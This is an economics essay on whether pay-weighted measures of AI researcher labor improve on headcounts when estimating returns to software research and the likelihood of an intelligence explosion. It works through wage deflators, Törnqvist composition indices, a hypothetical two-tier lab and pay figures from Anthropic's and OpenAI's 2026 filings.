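# Pay as a measure of AI research labor

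## Research input and why pay might measure it

Research input is the effort that goes into research over some period, made up of people's labor and the computing they use. Economists and forecasters who study artificial intelligence measure it to learn how much progress a given amount of effort produces. AI companies improve their systems partly by using more chips and partly by writing better software, which here includes training methods, model designs and data preparation as well as code. The software gains come from research, so comparing them with the growth in research effort shows how productive that research has been. For example, research was more productive if software improved quickly while effort barely grew than if the same gains required a tenfold increase in effort.

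The usual way to measure research labor is to count employees. An alternative is to weight each employee by pay, so a researcher who earns ten times as much as a colleague counts as ten times as much labor. Whether this is a better measure depends on what pay reflects.

### The research equation

Most work on this question uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how whole economies come by new technology. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI companies in this form:

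dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

A is software efficiency. If today's best software needs half as much computing as last year's for the same result, A has doubled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. F is research input, which combines labor with research compute (computing used for experiments and development, not for final training runs or serving users).

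The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress changes when more people work at the same time. It is usually at or below 1. When it is below 1, doubling F less than doubles the speed of progress, because parallel efforts overlap. The standard name for this is the stepping-on-toes effect (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last. Economists call this fishing out, and it happens because researchers tend to find the easy ideas early.

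Estimating λ and φ separately takes more data than anyone has for AI. In steady growth there is a shortcut. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A:

g_A = θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ

If that growth rate is constant, the right-hand side must be constant too, even though A and F are both rising. The term in A shrinks at the rate (1−φ)·g_A, the term in F grows at the rate λ·g_F, and the two have to cancel:

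λ · g_F = (1−φ) · g_A, and so r = λ/(1−φ) = g_A/g_F

The returns parameter r is therefore the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put rough numbers into it: efficiency triples each year, research input also triples, and r comes out at ln 3/ln 3, or 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division of growth rates the naive method and recommend it only for back-of-the-envelope work. It can mislead when growth is not steady. For AI companies, whose records are short and patchy, it is often what there is. (Notation varies. Erdil and colleagues write β for 1−φ, and Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity.)

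### Why it matters whether r is above 1

At present F grows because companies hire people and buy chips. If AI systems instead did all the research on a fixed stock of computing, better software would let the same chips do more research, so F would rise in proportion to A. Putting F = c·A into the growth equation makes the growth rate proportional to A raised to the power λ+φ−1. That power is positive exactly when λ is greater than 1−φ, that is, when r is above 1. Growth then speeds up as software improves, but it slows down if r is below 1.

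Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, it arrives in a month and a half, and if each later doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, each comes sooner than the last. Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice the work of the previous one, and slows down if it takes more. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the names "foom" and "fizzle"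 for these two outcomes.

An r above 1 does not by itself guarantee runaway progress. Whitfill and Wu show that if extra labor is a poor substitute for extra experiments, a fixed amount of computing caps F, and runaway progress then requires φ above 1, which they find fairly implausible. Ord adds that growth toward a vertical asymptote also requires the time per round of improvement to shrink toward zero. But within these models an r below 1 nearly rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, which is why people keep trying to estimate r.

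The estimates are awkwardly close to the threshold of 1. Epoch AI reports 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for the chess engine Stockfish, where the data are unusually good. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) estimates 1.07 for AI, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Forethought's best guess, after allowing for fixed hardware, is between 0.5 and 2.

With values like these, the answer can depend on how research input is measured. Input growth is the denominator of r. A higher estimate of it implies that each unit of effort achieved less, and so gives a lower r. Tadepalli's central estimates are 0.92 log points a year for efficiency growth and 0.86 for input growth. The input estimate comes from staff counts and means that staff grew by a factor of about 2.4 each year. With efficiency growth held at 0.92, r is 1.44 at the bottom of Tadepalli's range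 for input growth (0.64) and 0.80 at the top (1.15).

Uncertainty about efficiency growth is still a larger problem than uncertainty about research input. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 11% for learning the true research input. But the 11% depends on a range for research input centered on staff counts. If staff counts are the wrong measure, that range may be too narrow or in the wrong place.

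### What a headcount misses

Headcount is the number of people a company employs, each counted as one. A major advantage is that records of it usually exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but they warn that total staff is not the same as research staff. The commercial database that Whitfill and Wu used does not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so they had to assume that the ratio between the groups stayed constant.

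Even a headcount that included only researchers would count a new graduate and the inventor of a key method equally. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation treats research labor as a single stock, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Few people in the field would believe this, however many students there were.

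Differences in talent among researchers don't bias estimates of r as long as the mix of talent stays the same. If a company always employs one star for every fifty ordinary researchers, its headcount and its true labor input grow at the same rate, and only the growth rate enters r. But in a company that doubles in size every year, the mix very likely shifts. If the founding team was exceptional and later recruits were merely good, headcount overstates the growth of research input and the estimated r is too low. If the company became famous and began to attract better people than it started with, headcount understates that growth and the estimated r is too high. Forethought says that average researcher quality may have changed over the period behind one of its main estimates, for image recognition, but it has no data to correct for this.

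### The case for weighting by pay

Employers already have to judge who is worth what, and they lose money when they get it wrong. Weighting by pay borrows those judgments.

A researcher's marginal research contribution is the extra progress that results from adding that person. Suppose a senior researcher costs five times as much as a junior one but would add ten times as much progress. A company that wants the most research for its budget should hire more seniors and fewer juniors until an additional dollar spent on either brings the same gain. At that point, the ratio of their pay equals the ratio of their marginal research contributions, so a senior researcher paid five times as much as a junior one also contributes five times as much.

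Cunningham and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole research budget, which is split between people, experiments and running AI systems. If a company minimizes its costs, a 1% rise in one input raises total research input by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. Growth in total research input is then the average of the growth rates of the separate inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. They argue that even if companies choose badly, spending shares are informative because they reflect what a company believes each input is worth. They would like AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and role, so that different kinds of researcher could be treated as separate inputs. Nobody outside the companies has these figures, and pay is the closest public substitute.

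Economists have long used a similar measure to study research in other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) measures research by the effective number of researchers, which the OECD explains as total research spending divided by the wage rate for scientists in the country or industry concerned. If a standard scientist costs $250,000 a year, a company that spends $500 million a year on research has 2,000 effective researchers, however many people are on its staff. By this kind of measure, the paper found that the doubling of chip density known as Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

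Pay weighting only partly answers the objection about Radford and the students. Instead of counting one student as equal to one Radford, it uses a more sensible rate, perhaps fifty or five hundred students to one, but it still implies that enough students would add up to a Radford. Anyone who thinks some research is beyond most people, however many of them work on it, will find that a pay-weighted total has the same flaw as a headcount, though to a lesser degree.

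### A price can rise while the quantity stays the same

The main doubt about pay is that it is a price, so it can rise when the amount of research work doesn't. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who earn $500,000 each on average. A rival tries to hire them, and the company doubles their pay to keep them. Its wage bill, the total it spends on staff, goes from $50 million to $100 million, but the same 100 people are doing the same work. Anyone who used the wage bill to measure research input would conclude that input had doubled. Because measured input growth is the denominator of r, they would also conclude that r had fallen. This would make an acceleration look less likely, even though the research hadn't changed.

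Doubling spending may not double the amount of research, especially where spending is already large, and Erdil and colleagues list this among the standard pitfalls in estimating research returns. Growth in spending combines growth in prices with growth in quantities, so to isolate the quantities one divides spending by a price series, called a deflator. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made deflator fits AI research, where the price of computing falls fast and wages do not. Dividing by a wage may not solve the problem either. Erdil and colleagues note that the next researcher a company could hire may be less productive than its average researcher, in which case the money would buy less research than the division suggests.

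This doubt matters more for some uses of pay than for others. To compare two people at the same company in the same year, we only need their relative pay to be roughly right. Comparing this year's wage bill with last year's requires a way to tell whether researchers became better or just more expensive, which we can't determine from pay figures alone. A defender of pay weighting can stop comparing raw sums across years and still compare people, though even that fails if bidding raises the pay of a famous few and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

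### What a pay package contains

So far pay has been a single number. At an AI company it has several parts, and they behave differently.

Salary is a fixed sum paid every month. A bonus is extra cash, usually paid once a year, that depends on results or on the employer's discretion. Some companies also pay one for signing the contract. Benefits include health insurance and pension contributions. The rest of the pay is a stake in the company, normally in one of two forms. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Someone with an option to buy at $10 gains $20 if the share is worth $30, and nothing if it is worth $8. Restricted shares are shares that the company promises to hand over on later dates, typically at no cost to the employee. They keep some value unless the share price falls to zero.

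The employee does not own either form immediately. Promised shares become the employee's own through vesting, often in installments over several years. If an award vests evenly over four years, a researcher who leaves after two keeps half. A headline award of $4 million on those terms is therefore $1 million for each year of work, and the amount the researcher actually receives depends on what the shares are worth when they vest.

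The argument for pay weighting depends on total compensation (salary, bonus, benefits and shares or options), because that is what the employer gives up to employ someone. Total compensation is harder to find than salary. Whitfill and Wu calculated average pay from total staff spending in the accounts of DeepMind and, for some years, OpenAI. For the remaining companies and years, they used job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was 40% of total compensation. They note that the exact percentage doesn't matter if it stays constant. But if a researcher's salary stays at $300,000 while its share of total compensation falls from 40% to 20%, total compensation rises from $750,000 to $1.5 million, and a series based on salaries would show no change.

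## Turning pay into a quantity of labor

Economists turn pay records into a quantity of labor in two ways. One is to divide total pay by a standard worker's wage, which gives the number of standard workers the money would hire. The other is to count the workers of each type and use pay only to weight each type. Both methods are meant to improve on a headcount. They are easy to confuse, but they give very different answers at a company where pay is rising quickly.

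### Dividing spending by a wage

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, divides research spending by a wage to get the effective number of researchers. The wage is the average annual earnings of all people with four or more years of college, most of whom do no research.

Dividing research spending by a wage instead of by consumer prices accounts for wages rising faster than prices as a country gets richer. Clancy's review of Bloom and colleagues for the OECD gives an example. Suppose that, after inflation, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950 and $80 million in 2000, while a scientist's salary rises from $20,000 to $80,000. Correcting only for inflation would suggest that research had quadrupled, but dividing by the salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on equipment, the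 industry employs 500 actual scientists in each of those years. The effective number is higher because it also converts the equipment budget into scientists.

For Moore's law, the four economists collected the research spending of more than 35 multinational companies and used patents to estimate how much of it went to semiconductors. One version of their measure counts all the research spending of a specialist such as Intel. For a conglomerate such as IBM, it counts only a share of the spending, based on the share of the company's patents that were for semiconductors. The economists divided spending of this kind by the college wage to get the eighteenfold rise in researchers since the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, they divided investment in intellectual property, from the national accounts, by a wage for highly skilled workers. They compared the result with growth in total factor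 productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined.

The college wage may rise too slowly to be an accurate deflator. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented. Average graduate pay would then rise more slowly than the pay of a graduate of fixed ability. This would make research effort seem to grow faster than it does, and so exaggerate the fall in what each researcher achieves. They therefore repeated every calculation with two other deflators: the college wage with an extra 1% of growth each year, and GDP per person before adjusting for inflation, which their model also allows.

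With the adjusted college wage, research productivity (progress per effective researcher) falls by 5.8% a year for Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, and by 4.1% a year for the US economy between 1930 and 2015. With GDP per person, the falls are 5.6% and 4.4%. The original college wage grows one point a year more slowly than the adjusted one, so it implies falls of about 6.8% and 5.1%. Over 43 years, that one-point difference compounds to a factor of about 1.5, so the adjustment would reduce an eighteenfold rise in Moore's law researchers to roughly twelvefold. Even with this large correction, research productivity still falls.

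The same tables give values of 1−φ, the rate at which further progress gets harder. Deflating by the faster-growing wage gives 0.2 for Moore's law and 2.5 for the whole economy. If doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, r is the inverse of this number, about 5 for chip density and 0.4 for the economy. These values differ far more between fields than between deflators.

The appendix also compares the wage-deflated spending series for the US economy with a direct count of full-time-equivalent researchers, and the two are very similar. They could stay close only if spending per researcher rose at about the same rate as the skilled wage. At an AI company, average pay can more than double in a year when the skilled wage barely moves. Wage-deflated spending then rises much faster than the number of researchers, so the similarity in the US data offers little reassurance about using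 the measure for AI.

### The composition index

The other method comes from growth accounting, which divides a country's economic growth into a part due to more labor and capital and a part due to using them more productively. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, argued that economists had greatly overstated the second part because they had measured labor and capital badly. One error was adding up hours of work as if all hours were alike. If the number of well-paid workers grows faster than the number of badly paid ones, a plain total of hours understates the growth of labor. Economists tended to call this "quality change", but Jorgenson and Griliches called it an error of aggregation, because the total can be wrong even if no individual worker has improved.

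Their remedy is to measure the growth of each type of worker separately and then average the growth rates, weighting each type by its share of the wage bill. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same rule to a whole research budget. For types of worker, it holds if contributions are proportional to pay and if doubling every type would exactly double the total:

growth of L = Σ sᵢ · (growth of Nᵢ)

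L is total labor, Nᵢ is the number of workers of type i, and sᵢ is that type's share of the wage bill. Economists call this continuous version a Divisia index.

Pay records arrive once a year, and the shares change in between. The usual solution is to average the shares of the two years, which gives the Törnqvist index:

ln(L₂/L₁) = Σ ½(sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂) · ln(Nᵢ₂/Nᵢ₁)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two years. The exponential of the right-hand side is the growth factor L₂/L₁. For longer periods, one calculates the index for each pair of neighboring years and multiplies the results.

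The US government measures labor this way in its productivity statistics. According to its handbook entry *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the workers in each industry into 192 groups: eight by age, six by education, two by sex and two by whether they are employees or self-employed. Age stands in for experience, which the surveys don't record directly. The bureau weights the growth in each group's hours by the group's share of wage costs. It calls the difference between the growth of this index and the growth of plain hours labor composition.

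All the groups are defined by facts about the worker other than pay, and an index for an AI company would have to define its groups the same way. If an analyst defined a senior researcher as anyone earning more than $2 million, a company that raised ten people's pay from $1.5 million to $2.5 million would appear to have replaced ten ordinary researchers with ten senior ones. The index would rise even though the company had hired nobody and nobody's work had changed.

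The index assumes that relative wages equal relative marginal products. In *Notes on the Role of Education in Production Functions and Growth Accounting*, Griliches (1970) points out that as long as plumbers earn more than clergymen, an extra plumber adds more to measured labor than an extra clergyman. The absolute level of pay doesn't have to be right. A company that underpaid everyone by 30% would get the same index as one that paid everyone in full, because the pay shares would be the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the stronger assumption that markets are perfectly competitive, so every input earns the full value of its marginal product.

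The correction can matter a lot even when the mix changes slowly. Jorgenson and Griliches classified American men by years of schooling. In 1939, a man with at least four years of college earned about four times as much as one with four years of elementary school or less. Between 1940 and 1948, the workforce shifted toward the better educated, which raised labor input per hour by 6.45%, or about 0.8% a year. From 1945 to 1965, weighting labor by education raised the estimated growth of all inputs from 2.97% to 3.47% a year. This lowered estimated productivity growth, which is output growth minus input growth, from 0.58% to 0.10% a year. The more educated workforce therefore accounted for most of the growth that had been unexplained at that stage of their calculation.

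Edward Denison, another economist working on the sources of growth, thought the approach might count all progress as input growth by definition. Advances in knowledge make workers more productive and so raise their wages, and the higher wages might then be counted as more labor. Jorgenson and Griliches replied that this misreads their method. Counting price increases as quantity increases would indeed always reduce productivity growth to zero, but their index includes only the growth of quantities and uses prices only as weights. Denison's objection does apply fully to a wage bill divided by an outside wage. If better tools make AI researchers more valuable and their pay goes up, the raise counts as more research input, as though the company had hired more people.

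### A lab with two types of researcher

A hypothetical lab shows how much the measures can differ. In year 1 it employs 100 ordinary researchers at $0.5 million each and five stars at $2 million each. In year 2 it employs 150 ordinary researchers at $0.8 million each and ten stars at $10 million each. Over the same period, the general wage for skilled workers outside AI rises by 4%.

Headcount goes from 105 to 160, a growth factor of 1.52.

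The simplest way to account for the stars is to value both years' staff at year-1 wages. The year-1 staff cost $50 million for ordinary researchers and $10 million for stars, a total of $60 million. At the same wages, the year-2 staff would cost $75 million and $20 million, a total of $95 million. By this measure, labor grew by a factor of 1.58, slightly more than headcount, because the number of stars doubled while the number of ordinary researchers rose by half.

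There is no special reason to prefer year-1 wages. At year-2 wages, a star counts as 12.5 ordinary researchers instead of four, and labor grows by a factor of 1.69. The Törnqvist index falls between the two. The actual wage bill in year 2 is $120 million for ordinary researchers and $100 million for stars, so the stars' share rises from 17% to 45% and averages 31%. The ordinary researchers' share averages 69%. The index is then:

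ln(L₂/L₁) = 0.689 · ln(150/100) + 0.311 · ln(10/5) = 0.279 + 0.215 = 0.495

The exponential of 0.495 is 1.64. Dividing by the headcount factor of 1.52 gives 1.076, so the average researcher represents 7.6% more labor than a year earlier. This increase is about ten times the yearly shift that Jorgenson and Griliches found in the American workforce, but it is small compared with the change in pay.

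The wage bill rose from $60 million to $220 million, a factor of 3.67. The outside wage for skilled workers rose 4%, so dividing by 1.04 gives a 3.53-fold increase in the quantity of labor. If that wage was $200,000 in year 1, the lab's pay could have hired 300 skilled workers that year and about 1,058 in year 2.

The gap between 1.64 and 3.53 is due to rising pay. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the lab had kept the same 105 people and given them the year-2 salaries.

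| Measure of labor | Growth with the new hires | Growth if the same 105 people stay |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| Wage bill divided by the lab's own average pay | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| Staff valued at year-1 wages | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Törnqvist index | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Wage bill divided by an outside skilled wage | 3.53 | 2.08 |

Dividing the wage bill by the lab's own average pay gives back the headcount in both columns, because the wage bill is headcount times average pay. "Deflating by AI researchers' wages" therefore adds no information about quality if the deflator is an average over the same people whose pay is being deflated.

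Dividing by an outside wage gives:

wage bill / outside wage = headcount · (average AI pay / outside wage)

The ratio in parentheses is the AI premium, the average AI researcher's pay divided by the outside wage. If the premium is steady, however high, the measure grows at the same rate as headcount. Any rise in the premium counts in full as extra labor. In the example, average pay rises from $571,000 to $1.375 million, a factor of 2.41, and the premium rises by a factor of 2.31. Multiplying 2.31 by the headcount factor of 1.52 gives the measure's growth factor, 3.53.

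Pay affects the composition index only when the mix of researchers changes. The stars' huge raises increased their weight and moved the index from 1.58 to 1.64, but only because the number of stars was growing faster than the number of ordinary researchers. If both groups had grown by half, the index would have been 1.50 whatever anyone earned.

The methods also estimate different things. Dividing AI spending by an outside wage gives the amount of ordinary skilled labor the money could have hired elsewhere, which is a reasonable measure of what society gives up to do the research. A composition index estimates how much research labor the lab has, which is usually the relevant quantity for estimating r. Spending divided by an outside wage can also be used to estimate r, but only if the premium rises because researchers are getting better.

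### Which outside wage to use

The ideal outside wage to divide by would be the pay of people with fixed ability and training who could do AI research, but whose pay does not depend on AI companies' competition for staff. No such wage series exists, because the people most able to do AI research are also the ones whose pay that competition raises most.

Earnings of all college graduates avoid this problem, since AI researchers are a tiny fraction of graduates. But most graduates couldn't do AI research, and their average ability may change as college attendance spreads. GDP per person is an even broader measure. It has little to do with the cost of a researcher in any particular year, although over decades it follows the general rise in earnings.

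Software engineers do work much closer to AI research, but their pay has changed for reasons specific to their own job market. *Microsoft Says AI Has Boosted Worker Productivity. Their Pay Doesn’t Reflect It*, an article on the competition-policy site The Sling, reports that median pay for US computer programmers fell by 5.89% after inflation between 2022 and 2024. Total compensation for the median software engineer at large technology companies fell by 2.22%, according to figures reported by employees. Meanwhile, the article says, a small group of top coders was getting very large pay offers. With programmers' pay as the deflator, the same real spending on AI research would have counted as more labor in 2024 than in 2022. If AI tools lower demand for ordinary programmers, this could continue for years, and measured research input would rise because programmers' pay had fallen.

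Over a short period, the choice of outside wage makes little difference. In the example, an outside wage that doesn't rise gives a growth factor of 3.67, and one that rises by 10% gives 3.33. That difference is small compared with the gap between either figure and the composition index of 1.64. The adjustment of one percentage point a year that mattered over 43 years of Moore's law would change a three-year AI series by about 3%.

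The choice matters much more if the deflator comes from inside the AI industry. One could divide the lab's wage bill by the pay of its ordinary researchers, which rose by 60%. Labor then grows by a factor of 2.29. This removes the part of the pay rise that everyone at the lab received, but keeps the part that only stars received. It therefore counts a star as four ordinary researchers in year 1 and 12.5 in year 2. That could be right if, say, much larger computing budgets had made good judgment about experiments more valuable. But stars' relative pay could also have risen only because rivals were bidding for them. The composition index requires relative pay to match relative contribution within each year, but a rise in stars' relative pay changes only its weights and doesn't count each star as more labor.

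For these reasons, a college wage or a similarly broad wage series is probably best for comparing AI with other industries or making comparisons across several decades. For comparisons across a few years at one AI company, no outside wage solves the main problem, and switching between them mostly gives a false impression that the result has been tested.

### Differences within a grade

The composition index depends on its categories, and within each category it is still a headcount. In the example, each of the ten stars in year 2 counts the same as each of the five in year 1. If the lab paid $10 million because the new stars were better, the index does not include that improvement.

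As with a plain headcount, this does no harm if the mix of people inside each category stays the same. Griliches adds that only groups whose relative numbers have changed significantly are worth separating. But in a rapidly growing company, the mix can shift within a grade as well as across the whole staff, and the meaning of job titles can change, for example when the company offers senior titles to attract recruits.

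The error could go in either direction. If each star in year 2 is worth, on average, two of the stars in year 1, the lab has gone from five star-equivalents to 20, and the Törnqvist index with the same weights is 2.03 instead of 1.64. If the stars' quality is unchanged but the 50 additional ordinary researchers each contribute a fifth less than the original hundred, the index is 1.56, barely above the growth in headcount. If every raise beyond the 4% rise in outside wages reflected better people, the index would be about 3.6, close to the growth in the wage bill divided by the outside wage. The two methods disagree largely because a composition index treats none of a grade's pay rise as an improvement in quality, while dividing by an outside wage treats all of it beyond the rise in outside wages that way.

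Some evidence from research more broadly suggests that quality falls as a field expands. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) use data on how earnings are distributed in different sectors to model who chooses to become a researcher. They estimate that average ability has fallen substantially as the research sector has grown and drawn in people with less aptitude for the work. A good part of the apparent decline in research productivity would then be a temporary effect of expansion. It is less clear whether this applies to a leading AI company, since its average might rise while the average across AI research falls.

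An adjustment for researcher quality needs evidence separate from the research results, and without it the choice of units is arbitrary. Jorgenson and Griliches reject adjustments that infer quality from results because they remove productivity growth by definition. Estimates of r would be equally circular if faster software progress this year were taken as a sign that the new researchers were better, since software progress would then appear in both the numerator and the denominator.

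Pay within a grade could provide some separate evidence of whether newcomers are better or worse than the people who stayed. If those who stayed got raises of 60% and the grade's average pay also rose by 60%, the newcomers earn about as much as they do, and pay gives no sign of a difference in quality. If the average had doubled while those raises were still 60%, the newcomers would be earning considerably more. Part of that gap might reflect quality, but people who change jobs often earn more than equally good people who stay.

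Finer categories help only up to a point. If each person is a separate type, the formula fails whenever somebody joins or leaves, because the logarithm of a ratio involving zero is undefined. It also fails when a company creates a kind of job that didn't exist the year before. Jorgenson and Griliches mention this difficulty for new inputs, whose prices nobody can observe until they come onto the market. To include a lab's first star researchers, an analyst would have to estimate what they would have earned there a year earlier, perhaps from their pay at a rival.

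These calculations require staff numbers and pay by grade. An outsider who has only a total headcount and a total wage bill cannot calculate a composition index. For the lab in the example, they could calculate only 1.52 and 3.53. The true growth of research labor lies between those figures if the average researcher has not become less productive and the rise in the AI premium is at least as large as the rise in quality. That range is wide enough to change conclusions about r.

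## What company accounts and other records say about pay

Few AI companies publish both a headcount and a wage bill. Anthropic began to do so in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI publishes both for its British subsidiary but not for the whole group. For most other companies and years, the evidence comes from tax filings, visa applications, job advertisements and websites where employees enter their own pay. These records cover different people and leave out different parts of their pay, so their figures are seldom comparable.

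### Share prospectuses

A company that wants to list its shares in the United States has to publish a prospectus, Form S-1, containing its financial statements. Anthropic's first public version appeared on October 26, 2026, and an amended version on November 2 added figures for the third quarter. According to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), personnel costs in the amended filing were just over $1.7 billion for that quarter and $4.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. The quarterly figure includes salaries, bonuses, benefits, employer payroll taxes and $1.1 billion of stock-based compensation, the expense a company records for paying its staff in shares.

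Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30. Dividing the quarter's cost by that number gives $106,920 per employee per month, the figure in Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. This is too low, because 5,300 is the headcount on the last day of the quarter and the company was growing fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives a headcount of roughly 940 at the end of 2024, which implies growth of about 2.7-fold a year. If staff numbers grew at a steady rate, the average over any period is:

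average headcount = (N₂ − N₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the headcounts at the start and end of the period. For the third quarter this gives about 4,700 people, each costing about $121,000 a month, or $1.45 million a year. The error from using the final headcount grows over longer periods. Dividing the nine-month cost by the final headcount gives $1.2 million per person per year, compared with $1.7 million using the average headcount.

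Anthropic's personnel costs were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% on a year earlier, which implies about $538 million in the first half of 2025. Anthropic linked the rise to headcount growth, according to EconoTimes, but that can't explain all of it, because personnel costs grew 5.9-fold in one year while headcount grew only 5.6-fold in the 21 months from the end of 2024. If hiring was steady, headcount rose 2.7-fold between the two half-years and the annual cost per person rose 2.2-fold, from about $0.9 million to $1.9 million.

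That estimate depends on how many people Anthropic employed at the end of 2025, which was about 2,500 if growth was steady. The cost per person rose 2.4-fold if the true number was 2,000 and 1.9-fold if it was 3,500, so pay per person roughly doubled in either case.

Stock-based compensation made up $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase in Anthropic's staff spending in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written with ChatGPT, puts total stock-based compensation for the half at about $2.2 billion, which is plausible given the size of the increase. That is about $1.1 billion a quarter, the same as in the third quarter, when the company had more staff. The estimated cost per person therefore falls from $1.9 million a year in the first half to $1.45 million a year in the third quarter.

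Anthropic almost certainly did not cut pay by a quarter that summer. The expense for share awards depends on when a company promised them, what the shares were worth then, and which conditions must be met before employees own them. TecStudio's *Documento da Anthropic revela gasto de US$ 107 mil por mês* (2026) reports a warning in the filing that completing the listing will trigger billions of dollars of share expense at once, as early employees' restricted shares are released. This will be a much larger distortion. In any series built from these accounts, the wage bill will jump in that quarter even if Anthropic hires nobody.

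Anthropic's donation matching program, through which the company adds to what its employees give to charity, may or may not count as pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which lists "$2.0 billion of non-cash charges related to our donation matching program" in the third quarter. The charge is larger than the whole personnel line, so it must be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. The profit figures are consistent with this. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, which excludes stock-based compensation and charitable contributions. Adding $1.1 billion for the first and $2.0 billion for the second back to the operating loss of $567 million gives that figure.

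Counting matched donations as a benefit more than doubles the third-quarter cost per person. Employees can't spend the money, so excluding it probably gives a better measure of research labor. But a generous match may help Anthropic recruit people who plan to give away much of their wealth, and for them it could replace some ordinary pay.

Other published figures give a lower limit on the wage bill for 2023. Personnel costs that year were more than twice revenue, according to 杨. Hetzscholdt gives revenue of $41 million, so the wage bill was above $82 million. 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书里的秘密*, gives a headcount of 178 for that year, which makes the cost at least $460,000 per person. If 178 was the year-end figure, the average headcount was lower and the cost per person higher.

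Subtracting computing from total costs gives an upper limit on staff spending in 2024. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports an operating loss of $2.98 billion for that year. Adding revenue of $386 million gives operating expenses of about $3.4 billion. Computing accounted for roughly $2.4 billion of that, since the $7.33 billion spent on it in 2025 was three times the 2024 amount. That leaves at most $0.9 billion for staff and everything else.

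The same subtraction for 2025 leaves up to $5.3 billion, but the half-year figures give a narrower range. If personnel costs never fell from one half-year to the next, they were between $0.54 billion and $3.15 billion in the second half of 2025, and between $1.1 billion and $3.7 billion for the full year. If they grew steadily between the two known halves, the full-year total was about $1.8 billion.

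A prospectus is the best single record of a company's wage bill, because it counts all the staff and includes pay in shares. But it usually covers only a few years, and the figures for the most recent months are less reliable. Rijo notes that Anthropic's statements for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited.

The personnel line also leaves out work that AI systems do. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, describes a disclosure that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at list prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs in April 2026. Those personnel costs, which exclude stock compensation, averaged about $160 million a month in the first half of the year. Anthropic does not pay itself list prices, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of the AI work. A measure of research input should count that work as computing, but if the wage bill grows slowly from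 now on, the reason could be that models are doing tasks the company would once have hired people to do.

### Accounts filed in Britain

British companies above a certain size have to publish their total staff costs and their average number of employees over the year. Because the headcount is an average, it covers the same period as the costs, which avoids the problem with Anthropic's figures. But the accounts can appear late, since private companies have nine months after the end of their financial year to file.

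OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £60.7 million on staff in 2024 and £258 million in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). It employed an average of 110 people in 2025, at an average cost of £2.35 million each. The 2025 total included £87.3 million in wages and salaries (£794,000 per person) and £168 million in share awards (£1.5 million per person).

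Without an average headcount for 2024, it is unclear how much of the 4.25-fold rise in the wage bill came from hiring and how much from higher pay. The subsidiary would have had about 52 employees in 2024 if pay per person doubled, or 26 if it didn't change.

These accounts allow a rough test of Whitfill and Wu's assumption that salary is 40% of total compensation. At OpenAI's British arm in 2025, wages and salaries were £87.3 million, or 34% of staff costs. Dividing that figure by 0.4 would have given staff costs of £218 million, about 15% too low.

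At Anthropic, shares also seem to have become a larger part of personnel costs over time. Everything else made up about 30% of those costs in the first half of 2026 and probably closer to 45% a year earlier, although rounding in the published figures makes the earlier figure imprecise. An analyst who estimated total pay by multiplying salaries by a fixed factor would have missed part of its growth.

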